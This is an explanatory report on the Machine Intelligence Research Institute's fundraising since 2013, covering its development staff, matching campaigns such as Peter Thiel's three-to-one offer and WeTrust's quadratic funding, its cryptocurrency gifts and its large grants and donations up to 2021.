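# Fundraising at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013: staff, campaigns and major gifts

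## Who has raised money for MIRI since 2013?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research and public outreach to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By MIRI's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but within three years Yudkowsky had come to see a danger in it. The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other new technology. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. The institute had by then moved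 its training in clear thinking to a spin-off, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left research as its one focus. When it launched a new website a month later, MIRI described the change as a move from "movement-building" to technical research.

MIRI put most of the proceeds from the sale of the Summit into a special fund for researchers in "Friendly AI", its term for AI that is safe for people, and in its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) it asked supporters to cover daily operations. Nonprofits use the term "development" for raising money and maintaining relations with donors. Development staff keep records of who has given, thank them, answer their questions, write grant applications, plan public appeals and look for backers who will match other people's gifts. At MIRI, one person has seldom handled all these tasks. Development was central to the jobs of two staff members, Louie Helm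 and Colm Ó Riain, who both also recruited staff. Executives and operations staff did much of the rest.

### The vocabulary of MIRI's appeals

A fundraiser is a public appeal with a start date, an end date and usually a target. Many of MIRI's have been matching challenges, in which a backer promises to add a set amount for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. Muehlhauser (2013) announced one in July 2013 in *Greetings from the Executive Director*. Several major donors would match every gift dollar for dollar until 15 August, up to a total of $200,000, so MIRI could raise up to $400,000.

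A match is counterfactual if the charity would not have received the backer's money without the matched donations. Employer matches are usually counterfactual, since a company with no MIRI donors on its staff has no reason to give to MIRI. A match from a long-standing supporter who would have given the same amount anyway is not counterfactual.

MIRI often states its reserves, the money it has in hand, as the number of years of spending they would cover. It was already doing this soon after a change of leadership in late 2011, when *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity* told supporters that the institute had almost enough to get through the next year, provided it hired no more researchers.

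In May 2021 Colm Ó Riain announced what was then MIRI's largest gift. It was time-restricted, with $2.5 million available each year for four years and about $5.6 million more in 2025. Reserves that include such a gift can mislead, because the charity may spend the money only in stated amounts or after stated dates, and so may have little freedom to spend more in the current year.

### Louie Helm

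Helm held his title more than a year before the institute took the name MIRI. In MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who had just become executive director, called Helm "our Director of Development". Helm was one of seven staff, and his job covered donor relations, grant writing and recruiting. He also recruited Muehlhauser. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled that he had not thought himself special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow until Helm called him on Skype and persuaded him to.

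In December 2011 Helm finished setting up a donor database, with custom code that imported records of gifts from PayPal and Google Checkout. The institute had not known clearly who its supporters were. Around the same time, Michael Anissimov, the media director, wrote personal thank-you notes to hundreds of past donors.

Helm also worked on getting the institute a large grant of free advertising from Google. Google ordinarily gives nonprofits $10,000 a month in credit for search advertisements, and a charity that used the full amount three months in a row could then move up to $40,000 a month. By December 2011, Helm and Kevin Fischer had adjusted the institute's advertisements enough for it to qualify. In a post that MIRI (2014) published on 6 February, Helm estimated that the two of them had spent about 100 hours on this over several years, much of it as volunteers, and that upkeep took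 him an hour a month or less.

Helm wrote on MIRI's blog that the advertisements had brought little return, and he reported no donations from them. Over six months they drew about 250,000 visitors to the site, two thirds of its traffic. About 5,000 of them read at least one research paper. About 100 applied to research workshops, but none had yet qualified. Another 500 signed up for the newsletter, which Helm considered the real goal because it gave MIRI a second chance to reach them.

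By Helm's figures, six months of advertising at nearly $40,000 a month brought in 500 subscribers, at almost $480 each. Helm himself put the cost at $16 each and called that "pretty bad", but he probably mixed two periods, since $16 is one day's limit of $1,350 divided by one month's sign-ups. Still, MIRI could not have spent the credit on anything else, so even poor advertising was worth the hour of staff time it took each month. Helm thought most other charities could use the grant better, because little of MIRI's work made sense to a stranger who arrived from a search page.

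It is unclear whether Helm was still Director of Development after the change of name or had moved to a broader role. MIRI's July 2013 newsletter named him as the contact for questions about donating, and it also advertised for someone to write grant applications, which had been his task. That December, in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), Muehlhauser counted himself and Helm as MIRI's two executives. Neither text gives Helm a title. The latest post under his name on the blog concerns a local giving day on 6 May 2014. The date he left MIRI is undocumented.

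### The executive directors and Malo Bourgon

Even while MIRI had a Director of Development, the executive director was the one who asked donors for money. Helm posted the 2012 newsletters to the blog, but their opening letters were from Muehlhauser, as were the appeals of January and July 2013. Muehlhauser also reported on fundraising each year. In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he wrote that donations and grants had grown by about 75 per cent over 2012, but cautioned that the comparison was shaky because MIRI had become a very different organisation.

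Muehlhauser regarded fundraising as executive work and regretted how little time he had for it. For most of 2013, he and Helm had worked on payroll, software and office systems themselves. He wrote that the aim of fixing these was to give them both more time for strategy, fundraising and the research programme.

Nate Soares inherited the arrangement. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) told supporters that May that he was leaving for a research post at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and that Soares, then a MIRI researcher, would succeed him. When Soares appointed a chief operating officer the following spring, he said one benefit would be having more time for "strategy, recruiting, fundraising, and research". *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, the 2016 appeal to effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers),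 reads as if someone in charge of the budget wrote it. It thanks donors for making up a $160,000 shortfall and promises to "plan accordingly for more staff growth".

The new chief operating officer was Malo Bourgon, who had built many of the systems behind the appeals. According to MIRI's *Malo Bourgon*, he joined in 2012, shortly after finishing a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario. He started as a contractor, went full-time near the end of that year, and was a program management analyst until his promotion. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the promotion to 30 March 2016.

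Soares's post on MIRI's blog announcing Bourgon's promotion is the best account of Bourgon's fundraising work. Bourgon had designed the infrastructure for MIRI's fundraisers, including the live graphs that showed donors a campaign's progress. He had also developed the strategy for the 2014 giving day and led its execution, so the event that Helm announced on the blog was largely Bourgon's project. By 2016 he was representing MIRI in meetings with philanthropic organisations. Such an announcement is bound to be generous, but it describes specific work, and an earlier source supports the general picture. Muehlhauser wrote in December 2013 that Bourgon was by then testing and introducing most of the new systems. Bourgon did this work without a development title. He became chief executive in 2023, on trial from February and officially from June.

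### Colm Ó Riain

MIRI has no documented head of development for the two years after Helm's last post. Ó Riain joined in July 2016, according to Rethink Charity, a nonprofit that later appointed him to its board. Before joining MIRI, he spent 15 years in the video game industry, at companies including Electronic Arts and Activision, then worked in philanthropy at Zynga.org and Harmony Project Bay Area.

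Rethink Charity, in an undated notice, and MIRI, in early 2019, both gave his title as Head of Growth, but it is not clear that he had it from his first day. Like Helm before him, he worked on both fundraising and hiring. MIRI described him as coordinating its "philanthropic and recruitment strategy". The two tasks were more closely linked than they might be at another charity, because MIRI asked donors for money largely in order to hire. In its 2016 appeal, it told donors that gifts that winter would have an especially large effect on hiring plans for 2017 and 2018.

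Ó Riain's review of the 2018 fundraiser shows what the daily work involved. That winter MIRI took part in three matching schemes run by outsiders, each with its own rules and deadlines. One was Facebook's Giving Tuesday event, where the matching money ran out within seconds, and MIRI gave donors a tip sheet beforehand. Employers' matching programmes brought in over $62,000 more during the campaign. Somebody had to track all of these, explain them to supporters, count the results and thank the sponsors by name. Ó Riain also asked anyone who knew of matching opportunities for 2019 to write to him directly, so by then he was the donor contact, as Helm had been in 2013.

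He also signed the review of the 2019 fundraiser and the announcement of two major gifts in 2021. When MIRI announced a new structure in 2023, it named him among the staff who would work with Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, on explaining the risks of AI to the public. The announcement did not give him a title or mention fundraising in connection with him. MIRI's *Our Team* page did not list him in December 2024, which suggests that he had left by then, though the date of his departure, like Helm's, is undocumented.

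### Alex Vermeer and the present arrangement

Alex Vermeer, a friend of Bourgon's from Guelph, also joined in 2012. He became full-time in 2013 and was still a program management analyst in 2016. In the 2023 reorganisation he succeeded Bourgon as chief operating officer, a post he still holds. His official duties are operational. MIRI's *Alex Vermeer* lists work across all departments on plans, systems, recruitment and critical projects, and does not mention donors. Yet he wrote the December 2025 appeal, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. Muehlhauser and Soares had written earlier appeals as executive directors.

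MIRI does not appear to have a dedicated head of development today. MIRI said in 2023 that it prefers to keep the word "director" for board members, so a staff fundraiser would probably have a different title, and the lack of a Director of Development is weak evidence by itself. However, the 2023 announcement named heads of operations, finance, research and communications and none of fundraising, and the December 2024 team page had no development role under any name. Longterm Wiki's *Team*, a copy of MIRI's staff page from 20 March 2026 that cuts off partway down the list, shows five leaders: Bourgon, Soares, Yudkowsky, Vermeer and Jimmy Rintjema, the chief financial officer. The staff listed below them work in research, technical governance, communications and operations.

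## How did MIRI's matching campaigns work, and did they bring in new money?

MIRI's simplest kind of match was the dollar-for-dollar offer of summer 2013, capped at $200,000. In a footnote to the appeal, MIRI (2013) named the backers as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) reports that the institute posted on Facebook at 8:45 on the last evening that it still needed $555, and that Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount eight minutes later. The drive raised $400,000, half from donors and half from the backers, making it MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then.

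MIRI repeated the offer on the same terms a year later, with Tallinn and Schwall again as backers and Edwin Evans as the third. MIRI (2014) counted 116 donors, who must have given about $1,700 each on average to fill the $200,000 match. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) put the total at more than $400,000. The backers paid out in full in both summers, so these campaigns don't show what they would have done with unclaimed matching funds.

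### Peter Thiel's three-to-one offer

Between those two summers, MIRI ran a winter 2013 drive with a more elaborate match, funded by Peter Thiel, a technology investor who had supported the institute since its early years. He matched ordinary gifts dollar for dollar until 15 January 2014, but gave three dollars for each dollar from "new large donors". MIRI defined these as people who had previously given it less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. Thiel capped his contribution at $250,000.

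Donors could reach the $5,000 threshold by pledging six monthly payments of $834, and an employer's match counted towards it. Someone whose employer matched gifts could therefore qualify with $2,500, which would bring in $2,500 from the employer and $15,000 from Thiel, for a total of $20,000 including the donor's own gift.

Three-to-one gifts also used up the cap quickly. If ten new large donors each gave the minimum, Thiel would add $150,000 to their $50,000, and the next $100,000 in ordinary gifts would use up his remaining $100,000. The total would be $400,000, with $150,000 from donors and $250,000 from Thiel. With one-to-one matching throughout, donors would have to give $250,000 to get the same amount from him.

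MIRI had warned that it did not expect to reach the cap on its winter 2013 match without many gifts matched three-to-one. MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* reports ten new large donors, "an uncommonly high number", and a finish three weeks ahead of the deadline. Since each of the ten gave or pledged at least $5,000, donors and their employers cannot have supplied much more than $150,000 by the time they filled the cap. If any of the ten gave more than the minimum, the figure was lower. MIRI then referred undecided donors to the Center for Applied Rationality's fundraiser. The winter drive therefore probably raised less from donors than the summer one had, despite a larger match, but it brought in ten people who had never given to MIRI on that scale before.

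### Silicon Valley Gives

On 6 May 2014 MIRI competed for money from people with no connection to it, in a 24-hour appeal that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ran for local charities. Dozens of philanthropists put up matches and prizes. Microsoft (2014), one of the sponsors, reported that 14,889 donors gave $8,000,833 to 674 nonprofits that day.

MIRI told supporters that $250,000 in matching funds was available, with each match limited to a particular hour, and that the charity with the most individual donors each hour would win $2,000. It concentrated on the hourly prizes. The minimum gift of $10 counted as much as a gift of $10,000, and the same person could count again every hour, so a supporter could count 24 times by giving a total of $240.

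In the plan MIRI published beforehand, Malo Bourgon ranked the hours by how little competition he expected. The hour from 1 am Pacific time came first, then each hour up to 6 am, and he asked supporters abroad, who would be awake, to cover them. The organisers said in the comments on *Calling all MIRI supporters for unique May 6 giving* that they had no data on how many donors it would take to win an hour. They preferred winning a few hours by a wide margin to losing all of them narrowly.

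The race was close at first. One commenter estimated that MIRI and a rival each had about 34 donors in the opening hour, and that one more $10 gift might therefore be worth around $100 to MIRI. Apparently the event's software let each charity win only one hourly prize until MIRI contacted the people in charge and they fixed it. MIRI then won 20 hours in a row.

By one supporter's count, MIRI won 21 of the 24 hourly prizes and raised about $110,000 in all, including about $50,000 in donations. The prize count fits MIRI's win in the 1 am hour plus its later run of 20, and the dollar figures fit the "$60,000+" in matching and prizes that MIRI later reported. The hourly prizes account for $42,000 of that. Matching brought in less because all the charities drew on the same pools, which ran out fast. MIRI also narrowly missed the prize for the most donors over the whole day, which was Microsoft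 products and services nominally worth $250,000.

### WeTrust and quadratic funding

In 2018, WeTrust, a company with a donation platform for cryptocurrency, offered to match gifts in ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. It first announced a 100 per cent match up to $100,000, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Donation Platform WeTrust Spring Offers Matching Campaign Through Giving Tuesday* (2018). By the time MIRI and 17 other nonprofits took part, WeTrust had switched to a form of quadratic funding, a matching formula that again took the number of donors into account.

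Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts and F is the project's total. The match is F minus the sum of the gifts. If one person gives $100, F is $100 and there is no match. If four people give $25 each, the square roots add up to 20, so F is 20², or $400, and the match is $300. If a fifth person gives $1, the sum of the roots rises to 21 and F rises to $441, which adds $40 to the match.

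The formula is meant to solve free-riding, in which people give too little to things that benefit many others because each person weighs only their own benefit. Buterin and colleagues point out that an ordinary match does not solve this because it multiplies every gift by the same factor. Under their formula, one more dollar from donor i raises F by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars, which is largest for small gifts to projects with many donors. They prove that self-interested donors who act independently will then fund each project at the level that is best for the whole group.

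Such a match can become expensive. Ten people who give $10 each draw $900 in matching funds, but a hundred people who give $10 each draw $99,000. According to *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020), the money philanthropists must supply grows as fast as the square of the number of contributors. Organisers with a fixed pool therefore have to scale the matches down. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) analyses a version in which projects share only what is in the pool.

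MIRI's supporters never established which variant of the quadratic matching formula WeTrust had used. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*, some of them put great effort into working out how large donations could produce a match of 450 per cent on the minimum gift of 0.1 ETH. MIRI drew 64 qualifying donations totalling 147.751 ETH, and the Lupus Foundation came second with 22 donations totalling 23.851 ETH. MIRI received over 91 per cent of the matching money. A split in proportion to the sums donated would have given MIRI 86 per cent of what the two charities shared. The standard quadratic formula would have given it 95 per cent if the gifts to each charity were all the same size.

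WeTrust's match involved small sums. MIRI received ETH worth more than $31,000 "all told", which probably includes the donations as well as the match. It also reported that matching made up about 37 per cent of the $951,817 it raised in that campaign. Subtracting the other matches from that 37 per cent leaves roughly $20,000 for WeTrust's.

MIRI did well partly because its supporters coordinated. One recalled adding about $80 because someone at MIRI had told him that a gift of about that size would get a very good multiplier, while a much larger or smaller one would not. Although this was not cheating, the proof that quadratic funding is optimal depends on donors deciding separately. MIRI's share therefore reflects both how many supporters it had and how well they organised.

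### Facebook, poker players and employers

On the same Giving Tuesday, Facebook and PayPal offered $7 million to match gifts made on Facebook to almost any US charity, first come, first served. The matching money ran out in about 15 seconds. Supporters gave MIRI $61,023 on Facebook that day, and $40,072 of that was matched, from 20 gifts that 11 donors made in time.

MIRI's *Giving Tuesday 2019* (2019) advised donors to synchronise their clocks, test their cards beforehand and open a separate browser window for each gift. In 2018, one supporter had made eight donations within 21 seconds, and Facebook had matched five of them. In 2019, Facebook's $7 million matching fund ran out in under 14 seconds, and Facebook matched $45,915 of the $77,325 that MIRI's donors gave.

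Professional poker players matched much larger sums. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) explains that in December 2017 Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley offered to match $1 million in donations, dollar for dollar, across MIRI and nine other groups. They worked with Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which raises money for charity from poker players. Donors reached MIRI's cap of $300,000 within two weeks, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). The next year's campaign, the Double Up Drive, had a separate pool of $200,000 for MIRI and REG alone, supported specifically by the player Aaron Merchak. After the main pool ran out, Martin Crowley matched gifts that arrived on the last day. MIRI's donors drew a total of $229,000 in matching funds.

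Employer matching programmes were simpler for donors to use. Donors who used them in December 2017 gave over $100,000 in total, and the programmes added about $62,000 to the 2018 campaign.

### Would the backers have given anyway?

GiveWell considered offering a match in 2011 but decided against it because the matching donor would have given the money regardless. It could have found a large donor willing to present a planned gift as a match, but it thought that telling other people this would double their money would be dishonest.

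Jeff Kaufman, a donor who has written about matching for years, describes a range of cases in *The counterfactual validity of donation matching*. At one extreme, the funder gives less when others give more, cancelling out their gifts. At the other, the funder follows the terms of the match and would otherwise have funded something much less valuable. Kaufman advises donors to respect a match only when the funder would match gifts to any charity.

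Employers' programmes and Facebook's offer come close to that standard. WeTrust and the sponsors of Silicon Valley Gives would have given MIRI's share to the other participating charities if MIRI had not taken part. MIRI received about $230,000 from these outside sources, counting employers' money only for the 2018 campaign. It would not have received almost any of that money otherwise.

The summer matches of 2013 and 2014 and Thiel's offer came to $650,000, nearly three times as much, but the case that this was new money is much weaker. The backers included some of MIRI's established supporters, and two of them backed both summer drives. MIRI did not say what would happen to any matching money that donors failed to claim. It said that the Silicon Valley Gives money came from "sources that wouldn't have otherwise given to MIRI", but made no such claim about its own backers. Much of the $650,000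 would probably have reached MIRI without the matches.

Thiel's offer is the most likely exception. MIRI expected to miss the cap unless new donors came forward, so some of his money depended on them if he meant to keep to his terms. He also would not have needed a special rate for first-time large donors if he simply wanted MIRI to have $250,000.

It is harder to tell how much of the poker players' $529,000 was new money for MIRI. In 2017 they spread their offer over ten charities, so a donor who chose MIRI may well have moved matching money away from another group. In 2018 only MIRI and REG could draw on Merchak's pool, which makes it more likely that MIRI would have received a good part of it anyway. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* nonetheless counts three "counterfactual matching opportunities" in 2018, presumably WeTrust, Facebook and the Double Up Drive.

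GiveWell later changed its mind about matching and, according to Kaufman's *GiveWell Donation Matching* (2021), committed to verifying that each backer would not have given otherwise, partly by checking their giving history. MIRI's 2013 and 2014 appeals mention no such check. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a 2024 discussion, *Is donation-matching deceptive?*, that matching fundraisers generally overstate how much the match depends on other people's gifts.

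### Do matches make other donors give more?

Even if a backer would have given the money anyway, a match could bring in new money by persuading other people to give. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested this with letters to over 50,000 people who had previously given to a liberal American nonprofit. A random third received an ordinary appeal, and the rest received an offer of a match at one-to-one, two-to-one or three-to-one. The offer raised the share of people who gave by 22 per cent and the revenue per letter by 19 per cent. The higher ratios did no better than one-to-one.

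That evidence suggests Thiel could have raised as much by offering everyone a one-to-one match. But Karlan and List offered a ratio to people whatever they had given before and however much they gave now, whereas Thiel reserved his for newcomers who gave at least $5,000. That threshold may have led people to give $5,000 instead of $1,000, which a better rate on gifts of any size would not do. The ten new donors are consistent with this, though MIRI had no comparison group.

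The effect of matching also varies a lot. J-PAL's *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States* notes that the match raised revenue per letter by 55 per cent in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and did little in the others. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) found only weak evidence that matching worked in a mailing to nearly 20,000 previous donors to a charity.

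MIRI has a small group of donors, many of whom think hard about where their money does most good, so postal appeals may be a poor guide to their behaviour. A more relevant source is a survey of people who took part in the 2018 Facebook match, for which Avi Norowitz and other volunteers coordinated gifts to MIRI and other charities popular with effective altruists. In *EA Giving Tuesday Donation Matching Initiative 2018 Retrospective*, Norowitz reports that donors gave $719,000 through the volunteers' fundraising pages and said they would not otherwise have given 12 per cent of it, about $85,000, in 2018 or 2019. He calls the estimate highly uncertain. If the same share applied to the $200,000 that MIRI's donors gave in the summer of 2013, they would not otherwise have given about $24,000 of it.

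Some of the money that seemed new had only been given earlier than it otherwise would have been. One donor who gave $5,000 under Thiel's offer wrote that the gift came out of what he expected to give MIRI in the future. MIRI believed that matches attracted some donors. When its 2019 fundraiser fell well short of its goal, it suggested that having only one counterfactual match that year had put off its more "leverage-sensitive" supporters. It listed this as one of eight possible reasons and did not know how much each had mattered.

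## How did annual campaigns and cryptocurrency gifts change MIRI's finances from 2015 to 2021?

MIRI stopped organising its appeals around matches in the summer of 2015. In *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), it acknowledged that matching seemed to excite donors and that a deadline added urgency. But it wrote that most of its large donors were "happy to donate regardless of whether we raise matching funds", which supports the suspicion that much of the money in its earlier matches would have been given anyway. It mentioned doubts about matching from GiveWell and from Ben Kuhn, a writer on effective altruism. It objected that a match draws attention to dealings between small and large donors and away from the research they could fund.

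MIRI replaced the match with five targets and told donors what it would do at each. With $250,000 it could hire one to three more researchers and still keep a year's spending in reserve. With $500,000 it could grow to about ten core researchers, and with $1.5 million it could recruit mathematicians who had no previous interest in its work. At $3 million it would strengthen its basic operations. At $6 million, MIRI (2015) promised to become "a qualitatively different organization", with several teams taking different approaches to the problem.

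Soares (2015) told supporters that the usual matching donors had given directly to the campaign, so the total still included their money and can fairly be compared with earlier totals. The campaign raised $631,957, passing its second target and beating the previous record by more than $200,000.

MIRI ran a second campaign that December with four targets, described in Soares's *MIRI's 2015 winter fundraiser* (2015). The campaign passed the first target, $150,000, but not the second, $450,000. MIRI had again planned not to use matching, but a poker player known as Ferruell offered to match up to $50,000 in gifts made through Raising for Effective Giving.

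| Campaign | Dates | Targets | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Mid-July to late August | Five, from $250,000 to $6 million | $631,957 | 263 |
| Winter 2015 | December | Four, from $150,000 to $6 million | $351,298 | 175 |
| 2016 | 16 September to 31 October | $750,000, $1 million and $1.25 million | $589,248 | 251 |
| 2017 | December | $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 |
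| 2018 | 26 November to 31 December | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 |
| 2019 | December | $1 million | $601,120 | Over 259 |

Several of these figures vary between sources. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) gives the winter 2015 figures in the table, but MIRI later put that total at $328,148. For 2017, MIRI later counted 341 donors instead of 358. For 2018, the final progress bar on the appeal page showed $946,981 from 345 donors, which MIRI rounded to $947,000 a year later.

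Malo Bourgon judged the new format a success in MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016). The totals support his view, since MIRI's summer drives had averaged about $340,000 over the previous five years and its winter drives about $250,000. But interest in AI risk was also growing fast in 2015, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that gave MIRI grants that year, so the targets may explain only part of the growth. Fundraising grew even though Peter Thiel, who had funded the three-to-one match, stopped supporting MIRI in 2015.

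MIRI gradually set more modest targets. In 2016 it dropped the $6 million tier. That year's campaign ended $160,000 short of its lowest target, and gifts in November and December made up the difference. By 2019 MIRI had returned to setting a single target.

### The cryptocurrency boom of 2017

Cryptocurrency prices rose sharply in 2017, and some holders gave part of their gains to MIRI. The December campaign raised twice its top target and more than four times the previous year's total. Donors gave 66 per cent of the money, about $1.65 million, in cryptocurrency.

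A few donors gave about 90 per cent of the campaign's cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave ETH worth $763,970 near the end of the campaign. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin, and the poker players who funded that month's donation match gave $300,000, nearly all of it in bitcoin. Marius van Voorden, a bitcoin investor, gave $59,251.

An anonymous investor had already given MIRI $1.01 million in ETH that May. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) counts this as international support, so the investor presumably lived outside the United States. Together, the investor and Buterin gave about $1.77 million in ETH, which was 30 per cent of the $5,849,500 that MIRI raised in 2017 and about as much as it had spent in all of 2016.

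Cryptocurrency gifts made up about 42 per cent of MIRI's contributions in 2017. MIRI pointed out that it had still raised about $3.4 million without them, one and a half times its total for 2016. Some of that growth came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, whose funding rose from $500,000 in 2016 to $1.25 million in 2017. Excluding Open Philanthropy's money from both years and cryptocurrency from 2017, contributions rose from about $1.8 million to $2.15 million, a healthy increase of about a fifth but much smaller than the rise in total contributions.

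In the December campaign, MIRI also received $631,595 from 42 mid-sized donors, who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each. This was almost exactly what the whole summer 2015 campaign had raised.

MIRI used the windfall to grow faster. MIRI (2018) reported that it had run eight workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, expanded its summer internships and raised the pay of some staff who had earlier asked for low salaries. It had also become more willing to pay for senior people, such as the programmer Edward Kmett. It expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018, a level it had not planned to reach until 2019. Many of these costs would recur every year, even if the largest cryptocurrency gifts did not.

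### What happened when prices fell

MIRI based its 2018 fundraising targets on raising enough each year to pay for the next. By 25 November it had raised about $4.3 million, and it expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, or up to $5.5 million if it hired quickly. Its two targets, $500,000 and $1.2 million, would cover the shortfall at each level of spending.

Cryptocurrency prices were much lower by then, and holders supplied only about 6 per cent of the campaign's total, according to MIRI. Their donations fell from about $1.65 million to about $57,000. Earlier in the year, however, MIRI had received a surprise gift of $1.02 million, more than the entire winter campaign raised, from a donor whom MIRI's *September 2018 newsletter* (2018) calls "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2".

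Other donors gave about $666,000 to the 2018 campaign, down more than a fifth from about $850,000 in 2017. Both figures exclude cryptocurrency, including the poker players' 2017 match, which they paid in bitcoin. The 2018 campaign raised about $895,000 without cryptocurrency, but $229,000 of that came from the equivalent match and is also excluded here.

### Why did the 2019 campaign fall short?

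The 2019 campaign raised $601,120, about $399,000 below its target and $351,000 less than the year before. Besides the shortage of matching offers, Colm Ó Riain suggested seven possible reasons:

- Cryptocurrency was worth far less than in 2017, and some donors had told him they were waiting for a better ETH price.
- MIRI did not publish most of its research, which some donors disliked and others said left them unable to judge it.
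- Changes to US tax deductions in 2018 had led some supporters to alter the size and timing of their gifts.
- MIRI had grown so much that donors might expect an extra dollar to achieve less there than elsewhere.
- Between one and four large donors strongly affected each campaign's total, and many of them gave only once or irregularly.
- Some supporters who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate had since moved into jobs where they worked on the problems directly.
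- MIRI had encouraged people to give sooner rather than later, which may have drawn gifts forward into 2017 and 2018.

Three of the eight explanations can be checked against MIRI's figures. Large donors explain most of the difference between the 2017 and 2019 totals. The 2017 campaign included about $1.43 million from Buterin, Calderon and the poker players, equal to three quarters of that difference. In 2019, MIRI received no gift over $100,000 and only two over $50,000.

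Low cryptocurrency prices explain the gap with 2017 well but the drop after 2018 poorly. Cryptocurrency holders had given only about $57,000 in the 2018 campaign, so even if they had all stopped giving, that would account for a sixth of the drop. Low prices could still have mattered if they kept a large donor from returning.

The loss of matching money explains the drop much better. About $352,000 of the 2018 total came from matches. In 2019 Facebook's match brought in $45,915, and employers added an amount that MIRI did not publish. If employers gave as much as they had in 2018, matching money fell by about $244,000, or 70 per cent of the drop, while donors' own gifts fell from about $600,000 to roughly $490,000. The loss of matching money therefore probably mattered more than any loss of enthusiasm among donors.

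The tax changes already applied during the 2018 campaign, so they can explain a further fall in 2019 only if donors adjusted slowly or began to combine several years' gifts into one. Testing this or any of the other four reasons would require records of each donor's yearly gifts. The number of donors is not much use, because MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one and had significantly more of them in 2019.

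The $399,000 shortfall did little immediate damage. MIRI (2019) had budgeted $6.8 million for 2020, so the shortfall equaled about three weeks' spending. MIRI had hoped to start the year with enough reserves to last 1.25 to 1.5 years and started with enough for 1.2 to 1.4.

### What did outsiders think of the secrecy?

MIRI had published less and less of its research since early 2017, and by November 2018 its policy was to keep results private unless it had a reason to release them. Ó Riain noted that an outside review of the year's alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had raised the same concerns as his donors.

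The reviewer, who compares AI safety groups each year for people deciding where to give, had some sympathy for the policy because some research might be dangerous to share and donors should not push researchers to publish too early. But the reviewer was unwilling to fund people merely because they said they were doing good work. Silence could also mean that MIRI had produced nothing worth publishing, or that its researchers enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Talented teams have spent years in isolation on work that came to nothing. The reviewer also worried that keeping the best work private would make the field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

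Open Philanthropy had found MIRI hard to assess even before the policy. When it made its 2016 grant, it doubted the value of MIRI's approach and, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017), "had difficulty evaluating the technical quality of their research output".

The 2019 appeal probably did not reassure such donors. In it, Nate Soares reported that progress had been "slower than expected" but that he and his colleagues were becoming steadily less confused. Supporters had little published work to check either statement against. Soares was candid in including the bad news, though, and Ó Riain did not list it among his explanations.

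### Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant

Open Philanthropy kept increasing its support despite its earlier doubts. After giving $500,000 in 2016, it granted $3.75 million over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation through which its main funders give, also lists a grant of $2,652,500 over two years. In April 2020, MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750, its largest up to then. Including about $1.06 million still to come from a 2019 grant, MIRI expected an average of $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, roughly 60 per cent of its budget for those years.

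Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the pros and cons of supporting MIRI had changed little, and that it had set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee. The grant is therefore not evidence that MIRI had persuaded Open Philanthropy of the value of its research.

Part of this money also came from cryptocurrency. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records $6,243,750 from the foundation. The other $1.46 million was to come from a new partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Either within days or in a later update to the announcement, MIRI told readers that Open Philanthropy had decided against the partnership. A year later, MIRI still described the grant as about $7.7 million, so it probably received the full amount.

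### The gifts of May 2021

In 2021, the anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017 donated 3,001 MKR, the governance token of MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that runs a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. It could spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5,592,829 from 2025, under a time restriction described in MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant.

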